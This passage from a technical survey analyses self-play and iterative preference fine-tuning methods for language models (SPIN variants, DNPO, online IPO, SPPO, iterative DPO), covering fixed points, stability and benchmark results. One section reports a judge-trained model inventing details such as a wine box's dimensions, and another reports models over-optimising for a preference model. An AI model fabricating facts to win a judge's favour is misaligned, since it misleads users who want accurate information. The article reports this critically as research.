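S-SimPO moves away from the data even after a perfect match, and T-SPIN generally does too. In the two-response example, let $p$, $q$ and $o$ be the probabilities of A under the data, the current model and the first model. Counting the mixed pairs in both terms, as for SPIN, gives the exact minimum:

$$(\text{new odds of A})^{\alpha} = \frac{p(1-q) + \beta\,q(1-o)}{(1-p)\,q + \beta\,(1-q)\,o}$$

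Suppose the data and the current model both give A a probability of 80%, and the first model gave it 50%. At $\alpha = 1$, an exact round without the historical term takes the model to 50%. With the term included, the round takes it to 54% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 68% at $\beta = 1$. The historical term alone would set the log-odds of A to the current model's log-odds minus the first model's, divided by $\alpha$. The first model's log-odds are zero here, so the term alone would keep the model at 80%.

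That resistance depends on where the model started. If the first model had given A a probability of 95%, the historical term would count the drop to 80% as progress away from A. An exact round with $\beta = 0.1$ would then take the model to 48%, slightly past an even split.

For any number of responses and $\alpha = 1$, setting the derivative to zero at the data distribution shows that it is a fixed point only if

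$$p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) + \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

is the same for every possible response. Possible responses include gibberish, so a sensible answer would have to be about as improbable as gibberish. Real text doesn't meet this condition.

The historical term does make training more stable from round to round, though. The table shows exact training at $\alpha = 1$, starting from 50%, with the historical term added after the first round, as in the experiments.

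| β after the first round | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The fixed point is 67% in all three rows. In this example, the historical term damps the swings but does not bring the model closer to the data in the long run. As with SPIN, real rounds stop far short of these minima.

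### T-SPIN's scores, with and without the first model

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* tests T-SPIN on the same 50,000-example set-up as its SPIN runs, with $\alpha = 1$. It sets $\beta$ to zero in round 0, because the current model is then the first model, and to 0.1 in later rounds.

| Zephyr-7B | Measure | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
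| T-SPIN | Average of ten | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| | GSM8K | 25.85 | 36.20 | 40.64 | 40.69 | 40.71 | 40.67 |
| | IFEval | 2.76 | 7.02 | 26.98 | 27.67 | 29.15 | 31.08 |
| Without the historical term | Average of ten | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| | GSM8K | 25.85 | 36.20 | 29.89 | 38.95 | 41.71 | 38.12 |
| | IFEval | 2.76 | 7.02 | 10.46 | 21.87 | 20.10 | 23.20 |

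GSM8K and IFEval account for 88% of T-SPIN's gain. Without the historical term, the model improved more slowly and less smoothly, but it didn't collapse, and it finished above SPIN's score of 40.62. This doesn't fit well with the argument behind T-SPIN. Without that term, the loss depends only on the gap between the dataset response and the model's own, so by the vanishing-gap argument training should have become unstable.

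T-SPIN led the version without the historical term by 3.1 points in round 1 and by 1.7 in round 4. Some of this lead may come from extra data, because T-SPIN trains on 150,000 responses per round and the other version on 100,000. Giving the other version a second response from the current model would have tested this. Run-to-run variation, which was large for SPIN, may also explain some of the lead.

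On Mistral-7B, T-SPIN's average score rose in every round, from 42.51 to 45.02. Supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 examples reached 44.17, so T-SPIN did better with a quarter of the data. The claim that T-SPIN needs less data is weaker for Zephyr, which had already been trained on the full UltraChat set before T-SPIN began.

The first model answered the thank-you card prompt with a list of questions. After round 0, the model thanked three charities for their help after Hurricane Katrina. After round 1, it wrote five questions followed by a letter, and from round 2 onwards it wrote only a letter, with placeholders for the names, as in the data. By then the first model's list of questions must have been easy to tell apart from the current model's answer, so the historical term may have had little gradient left on prompts like this one.

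### Higher reward but lower likelihood

T-SPIN drops the reference model to remove the mismatch between reward and likelihood, which affected nearly half of SPIN's training samples in round 1. Under T-SPIN, the dataset responses had a higher average likelihood than the generated ones in each of the three rounds plotted.

T-SPIN's loss directly rewards that ordering, so the result is unsurprising and isn't clearly a good sign. If a model matched the data perfectly, its own responses and the data-set responses would be interchangeable, and the data-set response would be less likely in about half of the pairs. The "nearly half" figure is therefore not evidence of failure by itself. SPIN's lower *average* likelihood for data-set responses is more worrying.

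A variant of T-SPIN with $\pi_t$ restored as the reference scored lower in every round, according to a chart without printed values. The fixed points would suggest the opposite. With the reference, exact rounds can only come to rest at

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) - \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)}{1-\beta}$$

In the two-response example this is 83%, which is closer to the data's 80% than the 67% obtained without a reference. The scale of the reward may explain the poor scores. If the variant kept $\alpha = 1$, its pairs lost nearly all their weight once the two log-likelihoods had moved 5 units apart, while SPIN's pairs at $\lambda = 0.1$ did so only at 50 units.

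### Mixing past models

Earlier models can also serve as references or as additional opponents. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* does both in a method called α-SPIN. It splits SPIN's KL charge between the current model and the base model from which training started. Writing $\rho$ for the current model's share (the paper's α), the two charges combine into one:

$$\rho\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t) + (1-\rho)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{base}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_t^{\,\rho}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\rho}$$

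The loss is SPIN's with this geometric mixture as the reference. It is easy to compute, because the reference log-likelihood is a weighted average of two log-likelihoods and the normalising constant cancels in the gap. If all rejected responses come from the current model, the fixed point of exact rounds is

$$\pi \propto p_{\text{data}}^{\,w}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-w}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda(1-\rho)}$$

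The experiments used $\rho = 0.95$ because values below 0.8 kept the model too close to the base to improve much. With $\rho = 0.95$, $w$ is 0.995 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.8 for $\lambda = 5$, so the base model has little influence on the fixed point unless $\lambda$ is large.

α-SPIN also draws its rejected responses equally from the last $h$ models. With $h = 2$ this is the mixing in Chen and colleagues' own training. Using every past model is *fictitious play*, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

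Mixing two models restrains overshooting. For small errors near the data, exact SPIN rounds with $h = 2$ follow

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \frac{e_t + e_{t-1}}{2\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, errors grow by a factor of about 2.2 per round, compared with 9 when only the current model is used. The process still converges only if $\lambda > 1/2$. At $\lambda = 1$, ordinary SPIN would match the data distribution after one exactly solved round, but with mixing, errors shrink by only about 30% per round.

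The experiments used Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and trained only small added matrices. The table shows the average on the six leaderboard benchmarks.

| α-SPIN on Gemma-2B | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model only ($h = 1$) | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Last two models ($h = 2$) | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

Over half of the final difference comes from GSM8K, where mixing scored 21.23 and the other setting scored 18.12. The two settings are identical in round 0, when only one model exists, but their GSM8K scores already differed by 1.1 points in that round. The gain over SPIN itself is unknown because the paper compares α-SPIN with SPIN only in radar charts of MT-Bench categories, where α-SPIN looks better in the humanities and science.

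*Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) updates the opponent continuously instead of once per round. The opponent, whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's, rewrites a stretch of up to 256 tokens inside each data-set response, and the result becomes the rejected response. A buffer holds the latest 2,000 examples for training. The average moves halfway to the current weights every two steps, so weights from twenty steps ago contribute almost nothing to it. The method's record of earlier models must therefore be mostly in the buffer.

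With a DPO loss, the method averaged 65.21 on the six leaderboard benchmarks for Llama-3-8B, compared with 64.38 for SPIN. On Mistral-7B, it averaged 64.68 and SPIN averaged 64.57. Yin and colleagues also compared three reference models on Llama. The average was 64.45 with a fixed reference, 64.81 with a periodic copy of the current model, and 65.21 with the moving average. The three ranked in the same order on IFEval, so some updating of the reference seems to help.

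### A team of past models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, use the last three models as both opponents and references. Their method, TPAW, measures the reward against each reference separately:

$$P_j(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_j(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{TPAW}} = \sum_{j=t-2}^{t} \mathbb{E}\big[w_j\,\ell\big(k_j\,P_j(x,y) - P_j(x,y')\big)\big]$$

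The rejected response $y'$ can come from any of the three models. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and a reference gets a larger weight when the gap against it is smaller. This keeps training focused on comparisons that the model hasn't yet learned well.

The factor $k_j$ counters the fall in the data-set response's likelihood. It is 6 when that response is no more likely under the current model than under reference $j$, and 1 otherwise. If the data-set response has lost 5 units of log-likelihood and the rejected one 15, their rewards at $\lambda = 0.1$ are −0.5 and −1.5. SPIN then has a reward gap of 1 and raises the data-set response's likelihood with weight 0.27. TPAW multiplies −0.5 by 6, which changes the gap to −1.5 and increases the weight to 4.9. In the fourth round, the data-set responses' reward rose above zero with this factor and kept falling without it.

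If all three past models match the data distribution, the exact minimum of TPAW's loss is at that distribution. The factor $k_j$ can only raise the loss, so the earlier argument, which swaps the two responses, still holds.

The table gives average scores after four rounds on the original six-benchmark leaderboard and its harder successor.

| Model | Leaderboard | Start | SPIN | TPAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
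| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 56.28 | 57.61 | 57.76 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Successor | 13.40 | 14.14 | 14.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 63.93 | 64.88 | 65.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Successor | 17.69 | 19.60 | 20.84 |

The published errors for single benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.5 points for Qwen's average on the original leaderboard, so the 0.15-point lead there means little. The Llama results are more convincing, but TPAW's learning rate in the first two rounds was twice what Chen and colleagues used for SPIN. If the SPIN baseline kept their settings, the learning rate could explain part of the lead.

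When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen on GSM8K's training problems, TPAW scored 56.94% on the test and SPIN scored 54.59%. TPAW scored 55.65% with only one past model and 55.42% without the factor $k_j$. Each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so these last two are too close to tell which part matters more.

### The first model as a permanent loser

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the first model's text, but without a fixed set of good answers. In the method it builds on, the model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades them itself, and DPO then trains it to prefer the best to the worst. The best and worst answers improve together, and over four rounds the difference between their scores, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. This is much closer to a vanishing gap than anything in SPIN's training curves.

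The remedy takes the rejected answer from the first model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. On Llama-3.1-8B, this change alone raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate after four rounds from 19.92% to 25.73%. But the rejected answer is now the worst of fourteen instead of seven, so some of the improvement may come from selecting from a larger pool.

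## Letting a judge decide which response wins

SPIN, S-IPO and S-SimPO treat the dataset response as the better one in every pair. This is usually true early in training. Later, some of the model's own responses are as good as the dataset response or better, but training still makes them less likely.

This limits what the methods can achieve. Suppose response A is the better answer to a prompt, the data contain it 70% of the time, and the model already writes it 80% of the time. An exact SPIN round at $\lambda = 1$ lowers that to 70%, because SPIN's fixed point is the data distribution, including its worse answers.

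### Different formulas with the same result

Spreadsheet formulas make the problem easy to measure, because a computer can check whether two formulas give the same result. Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 53,000 questions about tables, each with a reference formula. `SUM(A1:A5)` and `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` are equally correct, but if the reference uses `SUM` and the model writes out the additions, SPIN makes the additions less likely. Another example may have the opposite effect. Xie calls these opposing updates contradictory gradients and argues that they destabilise training.

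With unlimited data, pairs whose two formulas look different but give the same right result would do no harm. They push the model toward a form in some cases and away from it in others, which is how SPIN learns how often the data use each form. The pushes balance once the model uses each form as often as the data do. But these pairs teach the model only about style, and they make up much of the training signal. In the first round, 71.4% of the model's training formulas matched the reference exactly, so those pairs had no gradient. Another 12.5% looked different but gave the right result. These were 44% of the pairs that could affect training, and their share rose to 51% by the fourth round.

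Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, runs both formulas and weights each pair by the outcome. A pair has weight 1 if the model's formula gives the wrong result and 0 if it doesn't run. If the two results agree, the weight is

$$w = 0.25 \times \frac{n_{\text{same}}}{n_{\text{same}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ count the round's non-identical formulas with matching and wrong results. The table shows how often the trained model reproduced the reference formula exactly. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 68.2%.

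| Exact match, % | SPIN | FormulaSPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Round 1 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| Round 2 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| Round 3 | 70.6 | 74.9 |

SPIN lost 1.3 points after its peak but still finished above supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's main results, FormulaSPIN scored 70.1% in round 0. Formulas gave the right result 81.1% of the time with supervised fine-tuning, 82.4% with SPIN and 87.1% with FormulaSPIN.

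According to the published counts, the weight $w$ stayed between 0.13 and 0.14 in every round. It therefore hardly adapted as the model improved, although Xie credits part of the gain to this adaptation. With $w$ set to zero, the model gave the right result 86.9% of the time, almost as often as with the full method, but exact matches fell to 70.1%. This suggests that ignoring equivalent formulas was enough for correctness, and that the small weight mainly made the model match the references' style.

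The weighting doesn't change SPIN's target. For any two formulas that run, $w$ multiplies the loss equally in both orders, so the best gap between them stays the same. The improvement must come from how the weighting distributes a limited amount of training. The data still limits the model. When Xie checked 500 reference formulas by hand, 18.3% could have been shorter or more idiomatic.

Xie also built a set of DPO pairs in which the model's formula could win. When two formulas gave the same result, GPT-4.1 chose between them, and the model's formula won 28.8% of all pairs. DPO on this set reached 72.2% exact matches and 84.5% correct results, close to FormulaSPIN after round 1. Xie concludes that feedback from running formulas is better than labels from a stronger model, but the DPO baseline doesn't appear to have been trained over repeated rounds.

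### Swapping the labels on chat data

Chat answers can't be checked by running them, so relabelling needs a judge. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare SPIN's answers with those in UltraChat, and in each round it rated around 30% of SPIN's answers as equal or better. Their method, DNPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to score both answers from 0 to 100 and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, or the data-set answer if the scores are tied.

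The model can now improve on the data, but only in ways that the judge rewards. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The data-set answer is a one-line refusal, while the model's answer describes a blouse from an invented purchase. Yang and colleagues present the model's answer as the better one. That answer is more useful if the user wants a piece of writing, but the same preference can reward invention when the user wants facts. When asked to describe a wine box that the prompt barely mentions, their trained model made up its dimensions, whereas the SPIN model replied that it lacked the details.

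GPT-4o-mini may be a poor choice of judge. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 37% of the time overall and 24% of the time on the length examples, which is worse than guessing. A rubric raised the overall figure to 64%. The examples were deliberately difficult, so its accuracy on ordinary pairs is probably higher.

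DNPO also adds trainable noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected response. Yang and colleagues say this is needed because the two responses' likelihoods are already far apart when a round begins, which leaves little loss to reduce. That can't be right for SPIN's loss, which starts at $\log 2$ however far apart the likelihoods are. The noise could still help by making pairs keep their weight for longer. Although it has a mean of zero, it lowers a token's average log-probability by up to half the noise variance. With a variance of 0.1 and 200 tokens, the reference log-likelihood falls by up to 10 units. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gap then starts at −1 instead of zero, much as if the loss had a target margin of 1.

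On Zephyr-7B, SPIN's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.6 in round 0 to 59.0 and then 58.6. DNPO, whose round 0 is ordinary SPIN, scored 60.4 in round 1 and 61.2 in round 3. On Llama-3.2-3B, DNPO finished 1.1 points ahead of SPIN. GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's answers to SPIN's by 57.5% to 28.1% in the last round, but this is weaker evidence because it also labelled the training pairs.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the likelihoods of SPIN's responses. After the first round, the likelihoods barely changed between rounds and stayed far from those of the data-set responses. SPIN had stalled well before matching the data, which is hard to reconcile with a vanishing gap. The paper lists one learning rate and one $\lambda$ (0.1), so the decline also fits the earlier suggestion that SPIN gets worse if later rounds keep the early settings.

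### Sampling both responses from the model

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose online IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. The current model writes both responses, so neither comes from a data set. A preference model trained on human comparisons then estimates which one people would prefer. Training uses the IPO loss with a fixed reference model. The current model samples new responses throughout training, so there are no separate rounds.

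Ordinary IPO finds the best model against a fixed source of responses, $\mu$. Online IPO replaces $\mu$ with the current model, but each update treats the sampled responses as given. Training can therefore come to rest only at a model that is the IPO solution against its own responses:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $p(y \succ \pi)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\pi$. The condition above also defines a Nash equilibrium in a game where two players each choose a model. If both choose $\pi$, neither can gain by switching alone. Each player's payoff is their model's win rate against the opponent's model, minus $\tau$ times their model's KL divergence from the reference, plus $\tau$ times that of the opponent's model.

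In the earlier example with four responses, IPO ranked $y_1$ above $y_4$ when 70% of the comparison responses were $y_2$, although $y_4$ beats every other response 75% of the time. Online IPO can't keep that ranking if the penalty is weak. Once the model mostly writes $y_1$, the response $y_4$ wins about 75% of its comparisons and $y_1$ only about 50%, so training shifts probability to $y_4$.

The argument depends on IPO's loss. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with only two possible responses, online DPO settles at the same point as online IPO only if people have no preference between them. The argument also requires both responses in each pair to come from the same distribution, so S-IPO has no such connection to a preference game.

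IPO-MD, a variant in the same paper, draws both responses from a mixture of the current and reference models:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} \propto \pi^{\,1-m}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,m}$$

At $m = 0$ this method is online IPO, and at $m = 1$ the model learns only to beat the reference. For values in between, the mixture settles at the Nash equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, $\tau/(1-m)$, and the trained model is the best reply to that mixture. At $m = 0.25$, the largest value tested, the penalty is a third larger than $\tau$. In practice, the method mixes the two models' scores one token at a time, which only approximates the formula.

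The methods were tested on news summaries with a 770-million-parameter model, three random seeds and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The DPO and SLiC baselines also used freshly sampled pairs.

| Opponent | Win rate of online IPO, % |
|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5 |
| Online DPO | 60.8 |
| Online SLiC | 60.8 |
| Nash-MD, an earlier game-based method | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1 |

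Online IPO's lead over IPO-MD is within the variation between seeds. Its win rate against reinforcement learning is probably inflated, because every other method's best checkpoint was chosen by its results against the reinforcement learning model. Beating these five opponents doesn't show that online IPO is near an equilibrium, which would require that no model could beat it by more than the penalty allows.

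Two related methods use separate rounds. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose SPPO, which samples several responses per prompt and estimates each one's win rate $\hat p$ against the others. It then fits each response's log-ratio separately, with the loss

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat p - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

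where $\eta$ sets the step size. For a single pair with a clear winner the targets are $+\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$, so unlike IPO, SPPO also fixes the level of the two likelihoods. (*S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the margin according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.)

INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), keeps IPO's paired form. In each round, the current model writes both responses, a judge labels them, and a squared loss pulls a difference of log-ratios towards $1/(2\eta)$. INPO has separate settings for the step size $\eta$ and the strength of the KL penalty.

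### Preferences that go round in circles

An equilibrium may exist without training reaching it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies exact IPO rounds in which both the reference model and the source of the responses can change:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\rho}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\rho}\,\exp\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu_t)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mu_t = \kappa\,\pi_t + (1-\kappa)\,\nu$$

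As in α-SPIN, $\rho$ is the current model's share of the reference, so the reference never changes when $\rho = 0$ and is always the latest model when $\rho = 1$. The current model also supplies a share $\kappa$ of the sampled responses, and the rest come from a fixed source $\nu$. SPPO's ideal update has $\rho = \kappa = 1$.

Take three responses, each of which beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the fixed reference and $\nu$ are uniform, so is the equilibrium. It is unstable when

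$$\rho^2 + \frac{a^2\kappa^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

A small error then grows as the model favours each response in turn. Suppose each response beats the next 75% of the time and all samples come from the current model. With a fixed reference, the process is unstable when $\tau$ is below 0.144. A general condition in the paper guarantees convergence in this case when $\tau$ is above 0.217.

If the reference always follows the model, the left side exceeds 1 for every $\tau$, unless none of the samples come from the current model. However, the growth in errors may be too slow to notice over a few rounds. At $\tau = 1$ errors grow by only about 1% per round, whereas at $\tau = 0.1$ they grow 17-fold in five rounds.

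As with SPIN, each round of real training moves the model only part of the way to the exact solution. With a fixed reference this helps, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the example becomes stable if each round covers less than about 65% of the distance. With a fully moving reference, smaller steps only slow the growth. This is consistent with SPPO's convergence theorem, which applies to the average of the models from all rounds, not the last one.

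The paper's simulations use HelpSteer, a data set in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, the simulation picks one quality at random and converts the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 sets of cyclic preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Cycles were rare even though judging each pair on a randomly chosen quality makes them more likely. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, the cyclic sets oscillated more, on average, when $\rho$ or $\kappa/\tau$ was larger. The simulations used only probabilities over four responses, not a language model.

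### When one response takes over

Consistent preferences are a more common danger. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, A's win rate is 0.25 higher than B's against any mixture of the two. Each exact IPO round therefore adds $0.25/\tau$ to the log-odds of A relative to the round's reference. At $\tau = 1$, starting from equal probabilities:

| Current model's share of the reference, ρ | Final probability of A |
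|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 92% |
| 1 | 100% |

IPO's finite target prevents collapse only while the reference stays fixed. With $\rho = 1$, the target resets every round, and A reaches 99.3% after 20 rounds. DPO has the same problem. If the labels reflect the 75% preference, each exact round adds $\log 3/\beta$ to the log-odds, or 1.1 at $\beta = 1$.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a version of this result for any number of responses. The proof assumes a strict ranking in which people prefer one response to another more strongly the further apart they rank. When $\rho = 1$, the model puts all its probability on the top response in the limit. For smaller $\rho$, the top response's final probability approaches 1 as $\kappa/(\tau(1-\rho))$ grows. The simulations on the 4,924 ranked sets are consistent with this, and the paper reports similar cycling and collapse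 for DPO.

### Repeated DPO on language models

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated DPO strengthens a trait. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on examples of a trait such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy. In each later round, the preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. No judge reads the responses, because the setup imitates users who always prefer newer models.

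Traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's model and used it as the DPO reference, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large data set, and even there the growth stopped after the second round. These results are consistent with the moving reference driving the growth, but the starting weights also differed between the two setups, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

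GPT-4o-mini judged that the answers stayed mostly coherent, although sentences became much shorter in one closely examined run. The outputs also became more varied at first, which doesn't fit a simple collapse onto one response.

T-SPIN's historical term makes the same comparison. The term's small weight and the human data should limit the effect, but Roe and colleagues' result is a reason to check for it.

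In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, using the model from each round as the reference for the next. They labelled the responses with a reward model, then flipped some labels at random. The table gives the win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Labels flipped | DPO, first round | DPO, second | DPO, third | With merged reference, third |
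|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |

DPO improved in every round when no labels were flipped, but peaked in the second round when 10% or 30% were flipped. Fu and Xue argue that errors from one round enter the next round's reference model and build up. Their remedy, TPMM-DPO, uses a weighted average of all the models so far as the reference, with the weights learned from preference data. It helped most at low noise. It added 6.9 points even when no labels were flipped, so it must do more than filter out label errors. Keeping earlier models in the reference also resembles lowering $\rho$, which would restrain the model even if every label were right.

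Random label flips are also less harmful than a real judge's errors, which tend to be systematic. Wu and colleagues report that models trained with repeated rounds of DPO or IPO tended to score worse on other benchmarks as they were optimised for PairRM, the small preference model that supplied the labels.

### What holds the model in place

The two set-ups behave differently when the model produces one response too often. Suppose the data contain A 80% of the time and the model writes it 95% of the time. Of the pairs that contain both A and B, A is the model's response in 83%, so SPIN mostly lowers A's probability. A judge who prefers A to B 75% of the time does so however common A has become. Only the reference model then limits how common A becomes, and that limit disappears if the reference is updated along with the model.

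| | Data-set response always wins | Judge chooses between the model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the target | The data distribution, for SPIN and S-IPO | The judge's preferences and the reference model |
| What can cause cycling | Steps that overshoot the data | Cyclic preferences, with large steps or a moving reference |
| What can cause collapse onto one response | Overshooting or overfitting, but not the ideal target | A consistent preference with a moving reference or a weak penalty |

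S-SimPO is the exception in the first column, because its entropy bonus pushes it away from the data towards more random text. The overoptimised summaries in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments suggest that leaving out the reference model would be even riskier with a judge.

Data sets also contain answers that the model would rarely write itself, whereas a judge can reward only what the model samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative methods for finding a Nash equilibrium can depend exponentially on the inverse of the KL penalty's strength, because updating the model may not explore enough. The paper's method deliberately searches for new responses and adds a term similar to supervised fine-tuning.
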